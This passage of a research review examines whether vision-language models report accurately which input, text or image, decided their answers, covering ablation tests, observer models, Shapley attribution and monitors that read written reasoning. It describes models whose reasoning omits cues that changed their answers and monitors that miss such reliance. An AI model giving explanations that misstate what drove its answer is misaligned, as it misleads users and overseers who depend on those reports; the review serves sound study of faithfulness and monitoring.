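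That reply is fair but incomplete, because what the result means depends on why the genres changed. If they changed because of what the poster depicts, the model misjudged the value of the missing evidence, and a user would respond by finding the poster. If almost any change to the prompt would have had the same effect, the model failed to predict its own instability, and a user would instead repeat the question several times.

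For films, instability could account for much of the result. Changing only the prompt altered nearly as many single-input answers as restoring an input did under the plain prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because asking for a detailed assessment is a bigger disturbance than adding a few words to a task description, but it does show that the genre lists change easily. This instability also inflates "both needed" in the retrospective results. If the model answers "Drama, Horror, Mystery" from the plot alone and "Drama, Horror" from both inputs, the rule counts the plot as insufficient, even if the poster had nothing to do with the missing genre.

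Maximum flow provides much better evidence that information made the difference. Adding the table of capacities to the drawing raised models' accuracy under the plain prompt by a median of 29.7 points. So at least that share of a typical model's answers went from wrong to right, and sensitivity to a new prompt alone would not produce such a consistent gain. Gemma 4 E2B improved from 21.9% to 71.1%. Yet no model in the study predicted a change on more than 0.8% of maximum-flow problems. The models did not predict that they would misread the drawing, and this finding does not depend on any assumptions about genre lists.

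### Audio, video and medical models

No one appears to have published a replication of the study. There also seems to be no equivalent test for audio, video or medical models, in which a model states which input it based its answer on and researchers check the statement by removing that input, although several studies are similar.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could tell how much a video reveals. Human annotators sorted 1,721 questions about 598 clips by whether the clip answered the question, offered clues, or offered nothing relevant. When the clip offered nothing relevant, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer 47.9% of the questions under a plain prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash 39.4%, and the eight open models between 2.9% and 26.5%. When the researchers removed the video, GPT-6.1 Terra declined only 5.2% of these questions.

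When a second prompt explicitly allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 78.0% of the questions with no relevant evidence, 19.6% of those with clues, and 0.3% of those that the video answers. This is good evidence that the model can tell these cases apart even though its default answers don't show it, and it is more convincing than the film flags. Zhang and colleagues also changed the default by training Qwen3-VL-8B on examples of careful guessing, which raised its rate of appropriate guesses on questions with clues from 1.6% to 40.4%.

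However, this test measures accuracy against the annotators' judgement of the video. A model can be right that a clip doesn't show the answer and still be wrong about whether more footage would change its own reply. To test that, the researchers would have to give the model more footage.

The closest medical test is in *Conviction Without Evidence* by Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026). They gave a model 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each written to require an image such as an X-ray or a heart trace, and replaced each image with a white rectangle. The system prompt allowed the model to abstain. The model pointed out the missing image on 35 questions but still confidently answered 29 of them.

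When the model notes that the image is missing but answers anyway, Felizzi and colleagues treat this as a failure to act on what it detected. By the standard of behavioural faithfulness, whether it is a failure depends on the question. In earlier runs, the model had given the same correct answer to 38 of the 60 questions with and without the image. On those questions, noting the missing image and answering anyway may accurately reflect how little the image matters to the answer. To score this, the model would first have to predict what it would answer with the image.

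*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) covers the ablation half of such a test, comparing a model's answers with the real image to its answers with a blank, shuffled, missing or misleading one. A different problem arises when one system explains another. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a language model that turns a table of each input's influence into prose. If the table gave weight to a test the patient never had, the prose repeated the error, and telling the language model that the test was missing did not fully prevent this.

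Audio research also has ways to measure a model's dependence on an input, which could be used to check self-reports. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) silenced short stretches of a recording and measured how much each one supported the model's own answer. This method could test a claim as specific as "I answered yes because of the bark at the start". An audio test should also allow a model to report that an input misled it, because an intact soundtrack lowered accuracy on average in seven of the ten models that Al Nazi and colleagues tested. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) examines explanations too, but only those in a model's written reasoning.

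*Devils in Question Relay* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes both sound and video, could name the input a question called for 99.85% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of self-reports, because the model was given only the text of the question and did not answer it, so it had not used any sound or video to report on.

The most capable current models have not been tested in this way. Javadov and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or any Gemini model, including Gemini 4 Argon.

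## Whether a report draws on self-knowledge or on plausible inference

Suppose a model reports that it would have named only "Drama" for the hotel film from the plot summary alone, and the single-input run confirms this. The report is faithful, but it could be so for either of two reasons. Some trace of how the model arrived at the genres may have shaped its report. Or the model may have inferred its reply from the inputs, as anyone who saw them could, since a story about two sisters and their late father sounds like a drama and a bloodied hand looks like horror.

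These explanations predict different reports when the plausible reply is wrong. If the model recognized the film from its summary, the summary alone may have led to "Drama, Horror", although nothing in the text suggests horror. A model with access to what drove its answer could report that it used only the summary, while a model reasoning from the inputs would miss this. A clinician needs the model to report what drove its answer, because she can judge for herself whether the scan or the written report contains the evidence for a diagnosis.

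Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without having to watch their own behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much privileged access a model needs to count as introspecting. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description.

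Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature, shows her the thermometer when she wakes, and she then says she has a fever. The fever helped cause her statement, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less.

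Taken literally, this stricter definition excludes all modality self-reports. A third party can run the model on the plot alone, which probably takes less compute than having it write a report. Experimenters grade the report against that same run, so no report can be more reliable than the run. That is a good reason to use ablation wherever possible. But to find out where a report comes from, the fair comparison is with a third party who can't run the model.

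### A second model as observer

The experimenter gives a second model, the observer, the summary, the poster and the first model's joint answer, and asks which genres the first model would name from each input alone. The experimenter then checks both the observer's predictions and the first model's self-reports against the first model's single-input runs. If the observer does equally well, the self-reports are no evidence of self-knowledge. If the self-reports are clearly more accurate, the first model has some information that the observer lacks.

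*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) similarly compared people's reports about the causes of their own behaviour with observers' guesses. The two often agreed, and the reports were often no more accurate than the guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people tend to judge which causes are plausible instead of consulting any record of what caused their behaviour.

Agreement between a self-report and an observer's guess doesn't show whether the report draws on self-knowledge or inference, because someone who remembers why she chose a coat will also agree with an observer who guesses well. The informative cases are those where the obvious explanation is wrong, so an experimenter should score them separately. For films, that means taking the items where the ablation contradicts the observer's guess and checking whether the self-reports were any more accurate.

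The experimenter should use several observers, including some stronger than the model under test, because a weak observer may do worse than the self-reports only because it misreads posters. One observer should be a fresh copy of the model, told that another system gave the answer. If the copy predicts the runs as well as the self-reports do, and both beat the other observers, the advantage comes from tendencies that the copy and the model share. When asked what the plot suggests, the copy names the genres it would choose itself, and the first model would usually choose the same ones.

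The first model can use the same shortcut. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can predict its own output by computing it, which they call a very limited kind of introspection. When a prompt asks for the genres from the plot alone, the model can try to ignore the poster and classify the film again. But the poster and the joint answer are still in its context, and they may make the new list more like the joint answer, so that the plot looks sufficient when it isn't.

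An observer can also study the first model beforehand. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. For the film task, the equivalent observer would train on the first model's ablation results for 200 films and predict the results for the other 100. It could learn, for example, that the first model rarely changes its answer when the poster is removed.

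Javadov and colleagues do not report an observer test, though anyone could add one once they release their item-by-item outputs. Their maximum-flow results suggest that the models relied on plausible inference rather than self-knowledge. Under the plain prompt, the models' accuracy from the drawing alone ranged from 21.9% to 73.4%. If the models had information about their own reading ability, the weaker ones should have predicted more changes when offered the table of capacities. But every model predicted almost none, as would an observer who knew only that the table and the drawing carry the same information.

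### Where the driving reports pointed

The driving questions provide more detailed evidence because the reports can also be compared with the annotated camera views. Three of the 55 questions had no single decisive view, leaving 52 questions and 504 model-question pairs.

In 291 pairings, the model's named answers implied that only one of the two camera sets was enough. That set contained the annotated view in 283 of them (97.3%). In the ablation runs, only one set proved to be enough in just 175 pairings, and that set contained the annotated view in 152 of them (86.9%). The reports thus matched the annotated evidence more closely than the models' own behaviour did.

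A model would produce this pattern if it inferred which set contained the evidence. Each image came with a label giving its set and its camera, so a model could find the image that shows a truck blocking the lane, read the label and name that set, with no information about its own behaviour. The front camera was the annotated one for 38 of the 52 questions, and the researchers split the cameras effectively at random. A rule that ignored the pictures and always named the set with the front camera would therefore pick the set containing the annotated view about 84% of the time on average.

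The results for individual models are more informative than the two percentages. GPT-5.6 Terra credited a single set on 34 questions, always the annotated one, but ablation identified a single set for this model on only eight questions. In at least 26 of the 34 cases, the report correctly located the evidence but was wrong about what the answer depended on. Claude Sonnet 5 credited a single set on 44 questions and ablation identified one on 18, so it also made this error at least 26 times.

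None of this proves that the models were inferring. A model with perfect self-knowledge would also name the annotated set whenever its answer depended on that set, as it often did. Every model was more accurate with the annotated view, by a median of 27.9 percentage points. The two percentages also cover different questions, because a model's report and its behaviour did not always single out a set on the same questions. Javadov and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a diagnostic rather than a separate finding.

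Ablation can also identify the wrong set of inputs when a model makes a slip or a lucky guess. Of the 23 cases in which the ablation result didn't match the annotated view, eight came from Gemma 4 E2B, which answered only 49.1% of the driving questions correctly with all six cameras. Leaving this model out raises the ablation figure to 90.6% and barely changes the figure for the reports. For the two proprietary models, the reports' figure is no higher than ablation's.

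The sample is also very small. The 504 pairings come from the same 52 questions, so a few odd questions could affect the results for all ten models. It would be better to use these questions to compare the self-reports with a second model's guesses. If the second model, given the six images and the first model's answer, matched the first model's ablation results as often as the self-reports did, the case that the self-reports draw on inference would be much stronger.

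### Keeping track of where content came from

To report that the truck was in the front camera's image, a model has to keep track of where a piece of content came from. Hua and colleagues call this source-modality monitoring. In their test of 11 VLMs with mismatched photographs and captions, they scored the answers for selectivity:

selectivity = share of answers taken from the requested input − share taken from the other input

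The score excludes answers based on neither input. A score of 1 means that the model always used the requested input, 0 means that it had no preference, and −1 means that it always used the wrong one. A model that describes the requested input 90 times in 100 and the other input 10 times scores 0.8. Ten of the 11 models scored above zero. InstructBLIP-7B, an older model, was the exception and described the wrong input more often than the requested one.

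A model could do this by relying on markers. Many VLM prompts enclose the image in special tokens, and in this test the word "Caption:" preceded the text. To measure how much the markers matter, Hua and colleagues removed or swapped them for three of the best models. Both changes lowered selectivity but left it above zero. If the models relied only on markers, removing them would have brought selectivity down to zero and swapping them would have reversed it, so the models must also use the content itself.

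Without the markers, the models still described the image reliably when asked for it, but their performance on the caption fell to around chance. An unlabeled caption is harder to identify than an unlabeled image because it is one stretch of text among several. The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL 32B did not need the marker when asked about "the text", but relied on it heavily when asked about "the document". Anyone who asks for a report about "the plot summary" should therefore label the summary clearly in the prompt. Otherwise, a false report may only mean that the model failed to identify which text the question referred to.

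The network's information about sources also causally affects its answers. Hua and colleagues trained small adjustments to the network's activity at the positions of the markers. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, these adjustments pushed selectivity close to −1 across many layers, so the model described the caption when asked for the image and the image when asked for the caption.

Knowing where information came from is different from knowing what decided an answer. People often remember where they read a rumour without knowing whether it changed their vote. A high selectivity score is also not evidence of privileged access, because an observer with the same photograph and caption can tell the two apart just as well.

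### What text-only experiments found

The published tests closest to the observer test used only text, and their results conflict. Song and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was high or low. Comşa and Shanahan had treated a correct answer to this question as a case of introspection, but Song and colleagues found no sign of privileged access.

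The models mostly judged temperature by the style of the sentence. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always reported a high temperature, and when it asked for a factual one, they nearly always reported a low temperature, whatever the actual setting. Song and colleagues then ran an observer test in which each model judged its own sentence just after writing it, and all four models judged sentences in a separate prompt that did not name the writer. The models were no better at judging their own sentences, and neither kind of judgement beat chance.

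That result is clearly negative, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to report. The software applies the setting after the network has calculated how probable each token is, so the only trace available to the network is in the tokens that the software picked. A poster, by contrast, affects the answer through the network's own activity, which a self-report could draw on. The experiment shows how easily a report can look introspective when it isn't, but it provides little evidence about whether models could report their use of an input.

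Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about short profiles of patients, employees and other people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer for a profile that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. Seeing the explanation reduced the predictors' error rate by between 11.0% and 36.5%, depending on which model they were predicting.

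Any sensible explanation might help in this way, so the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows how much of the gap each kind of explanation closed, averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
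| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The difference is statistically clear in every family but small. An outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit did not require access to the model that gave the answer.

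The remaining few points could have other sources. The models in four of the five families reason in writing before they answer, so they could consult what they wrote. Gemma 3 models don't, and their advantage was the smallest. Shared opinions could also explain the advantage. A model that generally treats chest pain as a strong sign of heart disease will mention chest pain in its explanation and rely on it for the next patient too. Its explanation then predicts its behaviour better than an outsider's would, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached this particular answer. Mayne and colleagues did not test a fresh copy of each model, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

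Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, choosing the men's deaths both times. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Randomness in the models' answers does not explain most such failures. For the two models whose answers the researchers sampled repeatedly, a predictor who knew each model's most likely answers could have closed 77.8% and 91.0% of the gap, compared with about 35% for the explanations.

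### Training models to report on themselves

The best way to rule out inference is to ask about something a model can't guess from what is plausible. Plunkett and colleagues did this by giving models arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. For each character, they assigned random weights from −100 to 100 to five features, such as ceiling height and floor area, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

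After this training, the models made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the actual weight of each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report the weights. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, and they couldn't infer the weights from common sense about condos. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The same models without the training, which were given the situation but had not learned the preferences, served as a comparison. Their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

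So the trained models had information about their own behaviour that an outsider lacked. It was far from complete, since a correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

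It is less clear that the models were introspecting, and the researchers take no position on this. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model both to choose low ceilings and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. The description would then be accurate without drawing on whatever produces the choices. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

The design would work well for modalities. An experimenter could train a VLM on film labels from invented critics. When the poster and plot conflict, half the critics follow the poster and the other half follow the plot. Because critics are assigned to these groups at random, an observer could not guess which input a given critic relies on. The experimenter would then ask the model which input matters to each critic and check its answers by swapping posters. No published study appears to have done this.

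Training a model on correct reports would be easy, because ablation supplies the right answers. The experimenter could run the model on each input alone for 200 films, train it to report the genres it gave for each input, and test it on the other 100 films. Training might change the model's answers, so the test has to use new ablation runs made afterwards.

A gain on such a test could still be misleading. Plunkett and colleagues studied reports about steady preferences that governed many choices, while a modality self-report is about one answer. A model could learn from training to claim "both needed" more often without being able to tell which films needed both. To detect this, the experimenter should train an observer on the same 200 films and compare its accuracy with the model's on the remaining 100. The self-reports are evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that they are more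 accurate than the observer film by film.

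## What written reasoning and explanations leave out about modality use

Modality self-reports would matter less if a model's ordinary output showed which input it had used. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning before the final answer, and most will explain an answer afterwards. Early experiments with text-only models gave reason to doubt that this writing shows what an answer depended on, and similar experiments with images have mostly strengthened that doubt.

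### Cues that change the answer

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A without mentioning the remark in its reasoning, the reasoning had left out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues more often than ordinary models do, but still often leave them out.

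The test can show that a model's written reasoning is incomplete, but not that it is complete. A model may mention one cue and omit another, or mention a cue that made no difference.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the test to images. They used 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. They put cues in the text, such as a hint naming an answer, asterisks around one option, or a different order of options, and in the picture, such as a printed hint, a thicker box around one object, or a mirrored layout. Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. When a model's answer followed the cue in both versions, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reasoning relied on the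 cue, dismissed it or never mentioned it.

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, acknowledged relying on the cues much more often than the others, which almost never did. But even these models acknowledged cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. The researchers suggest that an explicit hint may seem more reasonable to rely on. A hint may also be easier to acknowledge because it is already a sentence the model can repeat, whereas the model has to find words for the thickness of a box.

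The comparison is weaker for o4-mini and Gemini because it did not use their original reasoning. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers prompted Gemini to write its reasoning in its answer. A cue missing from these texts could still have appeared in the hidden reasoning.

A modality report can be correct even when the written reasoning omits the feature that decided the answer. If that feature was a thick box in the image, a report that the model used the image is correct, even if the reasoning describes only the objects' sizes. The same reasoning would also mislead the reader about the modality if asterisks in the text had decided the answer. Removing the whole image would not reveal the mistake in the first case, where the reasoning identifies the right input but the wrong feature of it.

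Sometimes the reasoning shows that something is missing. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning and suggest using it as a warning sign. But the inconsistency doesn't identify the cause, and the sign would be absent if the model wrote a more coherent justification.

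### Dividing an answer between text and image

Shapley values estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output without relying on what the model wrote about it. The Shapley value for a part of the input is the change in output from adding that part, averaged over many combinations of the other parts. Suppose the model gives "Horror" a probability of 0.2 with neither the plot nor the poster, 0.3 with only the plot, 0.7 with only the poster and 0.9 with both. Adding the poster raises the probability by 0.5 without the plot and by 0.6 with it, so the poster's Shapley value is 0.55. Adding the plot raises it by 0.1 without the poster and by 0.2 with it, so the plot's value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

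For an input with p parts, the Shapley value of part j is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of parts that excludes j. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the probability of the output when the model has only those parts. The first bracket weights each comparison. With two parts, both comparisons have a weight of one half, as in the film example.

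Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied this to individual text tokens and image patches. An input with 36 of each would need 2⁷² runs, so they estimated the values from a random sample of 2p + 1 combinations, or 145 in this case. Their measure MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values for the text tokens, Φ_T, and for the image patches, Φ_I:

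text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

The image share is the remainder. When the output has several tokens, the measure scales the values for each output token and then averages them. It uses absolute values, so a patch that makes the answer less likely adds as much to the image share as one that makes it more likely by the same amount.

A second measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, this time with their signs. A score of 1 means that the patterns match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. If the words "late father" drove the answer but the picture of the hand drove the explanation, the score would be close to zero.

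Parcalabescu and Frank tested four open 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023 and 2024. The table gives their averages for 100 questions from VQA, a dataset of open-ended questions about photographs. The last column compares the answer with the explanation the model gave afterwards.

| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after the answer | Text share, reasoning before the answer | CC-SHAP |
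|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 |

Text contributed more than images to both answers and explanations, but images contributed more to explanations than to answers. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's image share rose from 3% for answers to 31% for explanations, while the share barely changed for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest and most consistent of the four models. Across all the datasets, text shares were between 1 and 30 points lower for explanations than for answers.

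The text shares are high partly because the text includes the question. Without "What colour is the street paint?", a model would have no basis for answering "yellow", however well it processes the image of the street. A text share of 97% therefore can't be used to check a claim that the plot summary mattered more than the poster. To test that claim, an experimenter would need to measure the summary's contribution separately from that of the instructions.

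A model has to use the poster to write about it, whatever it claims, so the difference between answers and explanations could lead a reader to give the image too much credit. For example, a model needs the image to write "The poster shows only a portrait, so I ignored it," even though that explanation says the image played no part. MM-SHAP measures how much each input contributed to the words, but someone still has to read the explanation to find out which input the model claims to have used.

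Javadov and colleagues found the opposite error on films, where the models' self-reports were "text only" too often. The two results are compatible because the models differ, the film prompt explicitly allowed an input to be called irrelevant, and an explanation can contain many details from the poster while attributing the answer to the plot. Together, they rule out a simple correction, such as always discounting a model's claims about images.

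Parcalabescu and Frank prefer CC-SHAP to tests that edit the input and check whether the answer changes, because those tests disagree with one another. On VQA, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's reasoning scored 0% on a version of Turpin's test and 100% on a test that cut the reasoning short. On a task that required choosing between two captions, it scored 64% and 36% respectively. Part of the problem is that open-ended answers are hard to compare. In one case, an edit changed the stated location of a horse from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection", and it is unclear whether that counts as a different answer.

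CC-SHAP avoids this decision because it works with probabilities, but it still depends on removing parts of the input. Inputs with random words and patches missing resemble ordinary inputs even less than a summary without a poster does. The calculation took about 7 minutes per example on a data-centre graphics processor, or 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models. CC-SHAP also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

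### Another model as reader

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outside model could tell from written reasoning which input had decided an answer. The researchers used maths problems with the whole question in the picture, then added a line of text suggesting a wrong answer. Depending on the version, the suggestion was presented as coming from the user, a Stanford professor, a bribed member of staff or a line of debugging output. The picture was enough to solve the problem, so a model that switched to the suggested answer was relying on the text.

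Four Qwen models answered each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without. The researchers kept only problems that a model usually got right without the hint. They defined the hint's total effect as the increase in how often the model chose the suggested answer. If a model chooses that answer 10% of the time without the hint and 70% with it, the total effect is 60 points, and at least six-sevenths of the matching answers given with the hint are due to it. The professor's hint had more effect than the user's, and the debugging line had the least.

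A monitor, usually Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the reasoning. In one task, the researchers showed it the hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, they didn't mention a hint. They describe this second task as deciding whether the model relied mainly on text or on the image, but the question in the prompt was whether the model had reached its answer through meaningful use of the image, which is slightly different.

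The score is sensitivity, the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor detects, multiplied by specificity, the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A perfect monitor scores 1.0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A monitor that attributes every answer to the text scores zero because its specificity is zero. The researchers also use the total effect to adjust for answers that matched the hint by chance.

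Which monitor did better differed between the two kinds of model. The hints seldom appeared in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL, which has no special training in reasoning, so the monitor that was given the hints did relatively poorly. The monitor that judged image use did better because the model's short reasoning often clearly contradicted the picture or the final answer. The hints appeared more often in the reasoning of the Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which are trained to reason, so the monitor with the hints did better. But these models' long, detailed discussions of the diagram often led the other monitor to conclude that the image had decided the answer.

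In one problem, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking calculated from the diagram that a tangent was 2√3 long, which was option D, and confirmed the length by another method. It then chose option C because the professor had suggested it. The monitor that checked for use of the hint detected this. The monitor that checked for image use judged most of the reasoning correctly but missed the sentence in which the model switched to C. It concluded that the answer came from the image, although it had been instructed not to count answers that contradicted the model's own observations.

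The monitor's success with shorter reasoning may not carry over to other tasks either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, wrote that this wasn't an option, and chose the hinted answer of 90°. The monitor classified the model as not having used the image, mainly because the answer didn't follow from the calculation. An ordinary mistake with no hint could look the same. If the text had suggested the right answer, there would have been no mismatch to detect. The plot and poster of the hotel film support compatible answers, so a monitor would have much less evidence there.

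A different monitor doesn't seem to solve the problem. InternVL3-38B was worse than Qwen3-VL-32B at judging image use, and GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tried with only one hint and two models, was about as good. Printing the hint in the picture had a similar effect on the answers for most hints. A model that follows a printed hint is relying on the image even though it ignores the diagram, so whether it used "the image" is the wrong question, as it was with the thick box.

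Reasoning can improve a model's answers even when it gives a poor account of which input decided them. On 436 maths problems with full text and a diagram, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking initially got 309 wrong. Reasoning corrected 185 of these and made only 5 of its 127 right answers wrong. For the Instruct version, reasoning corrected 96 answers and made 30 right ones wrong. But in a related test, for at least half of the problems the Instruct version ended up getting right, it already favoured its final answer before it wrote any reasoning, so the reasoning could not have led it to that answer in the first place.

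Long reasoning may also change which input affects the answer. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare pairs of nearly identical images. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention to the image tokens fell as the model wrote more. Attention measures how strongly the network draws on each earlier token, and is only a rough guide to what affects the answer. Still, this suggests that later steps may depend more on what the model has already written than on the image. An incorrect description of the image early in the reasoning could then affect the answer.

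The benchmark's main faithfulness score is less useful here because it doesn't measure which evidence the answer depended on, and the task had no competing text that could have misled the model. The score measures how well a model's reasoning matches the actual differences between two images. GLM-4.5V scored only 58.3%, although it detected that the images differed in 92.5% of pairs, so it was better at noticing a change than at describing it correctly.

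### Rules about colour

A stated rule is easier to check than a long chain of thought. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour before the object counts as that colour. They then showed the models outline drawings with 0% to 100% of the white area recoloured and asked what colour the object was. A model that states a 50% threshold should call an apple with 20% red pixels white and one with 70% red pixels red.

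The drawings showed objects in their usual colours, the same kinds of object in unusual colours, and plain shapes such as pentagons. In one example, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50%, observed that an apple was "predominantly white", and answered "red". Nemitz and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. That figure appears to be for the hardest levels of colouring, because the models followed their rules almost perfectly when the object was fully white or fully coloured. Averaged over all levels, GPT-5-mini's answers differed from what its rule required by about 25 points for objects in their usual colours and 12 points for shapes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed its rule most closely, with gaps of 8.6 and 6.4 points.

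When asked for the percentage of coloured pixels, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 gave estimates close to the true figures, so poor perception doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's failures. The other three models tended to overestimate, which could account for some of their violations.

The rules that models stated were also unstable, which suggests the models had no settled rule to report. When a model could see the drawing, the threshold it stated rose with the amount of colour, by 2 to 3 points for every 10 points of colouring in Qwen3.5-9B and by less than 1 point in GPT-5. There was no such trend when the model had to state its rule before seeing a drawing. Across four prompts about an apple that was 10% red, Claude Opus 4.6 gave thresholds of 30%, 30%, 75% and 65%, and called the 75% figure an industry standard.

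The study's evidence is more mixed than its title, which says that humans follow their rules while VLMs don't. The 173 participants set an average threshold of 60% when asked before they saw the drawings and 52% when asked afterwards, but their answers implied thresholds of only 33% and 26%. For the most ambiguous drawings, they followed their stated rules only about 30% of the time, below GPT-5-mini's lowest rate of roughly 40%.

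Nemitz and colleagues argue that people try to follow their rules but overestimate how much of an object is coloured. When they used the thresholds implied by people's answers instead of the stated ones, agreement stayed above 80%. But a threshold derived from someone's answers is bound to fit those answers fairly well. In earlier research, people overestimated coloured areas by 10% to 20%. That seems too little to explain why the stated thresholds were about twice as high as the actual ones.

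The type of object made almost no difference to people, which is a stronger contrast with the models. At similar amounts of colour and line, the models followed their rules less often on objects in their usual colours than on shapes, by 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 25 to 32 points for the others. People followed their rules 2 points more often on the objects, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' knowledge of objects such as apples was affecting answers that, by their own rules, should have depended only on the pixels.

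Results for unusual colours complicate this explanation. Models also broke their rules when they called a mostly white strawberry blue, which knowing that strawberries are red doesn't directly explain. Perhaps the models expected a strawberry to have some colour and so discounted the white areas, but the study did not test this.

### Prior knowledge as a third source

The clearest cases are drawings with no colour. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B still gave a colour for 15% to 25% of completely white objects, but never for white shapes. Suppose one of them calls a white apple red, and a user asks whether the answer came from the text or the image. Neither reply would be correct, because the text doesn't give the apple's colour, the apple in the image has no red in it, and the model's answer came from what it learned in training.

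Ablation can make a wrong self-report look right. A model that sees a drawing and answers "red" to the question "What colour is the apple in the image?" may well give the same answer after the experimenter removes the drawing. A self-report of "text only" would then pass the test, although the text named the apple without giving its colour, which the model supplied from prior knowledge. Similarly, a medical referral that mentions decades of smoking could lead a model to report a tumour, even though the referral contains no finding from the scan.

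Shapley values don't solve this problem. They divide up only the change from the output with no inputs, so they leave out any knowledge that affects the answer without being triggered by an input. In the film example, the 0.2 probability of "Horror" without the plot or poster is assigned to neither. If an input triggers the model's stored knowledge, the effect of that knowledge is attributed to the input. A poster that lets the model recognize a famous film will therefore get a high share, even if nothing on it suggests the genre.

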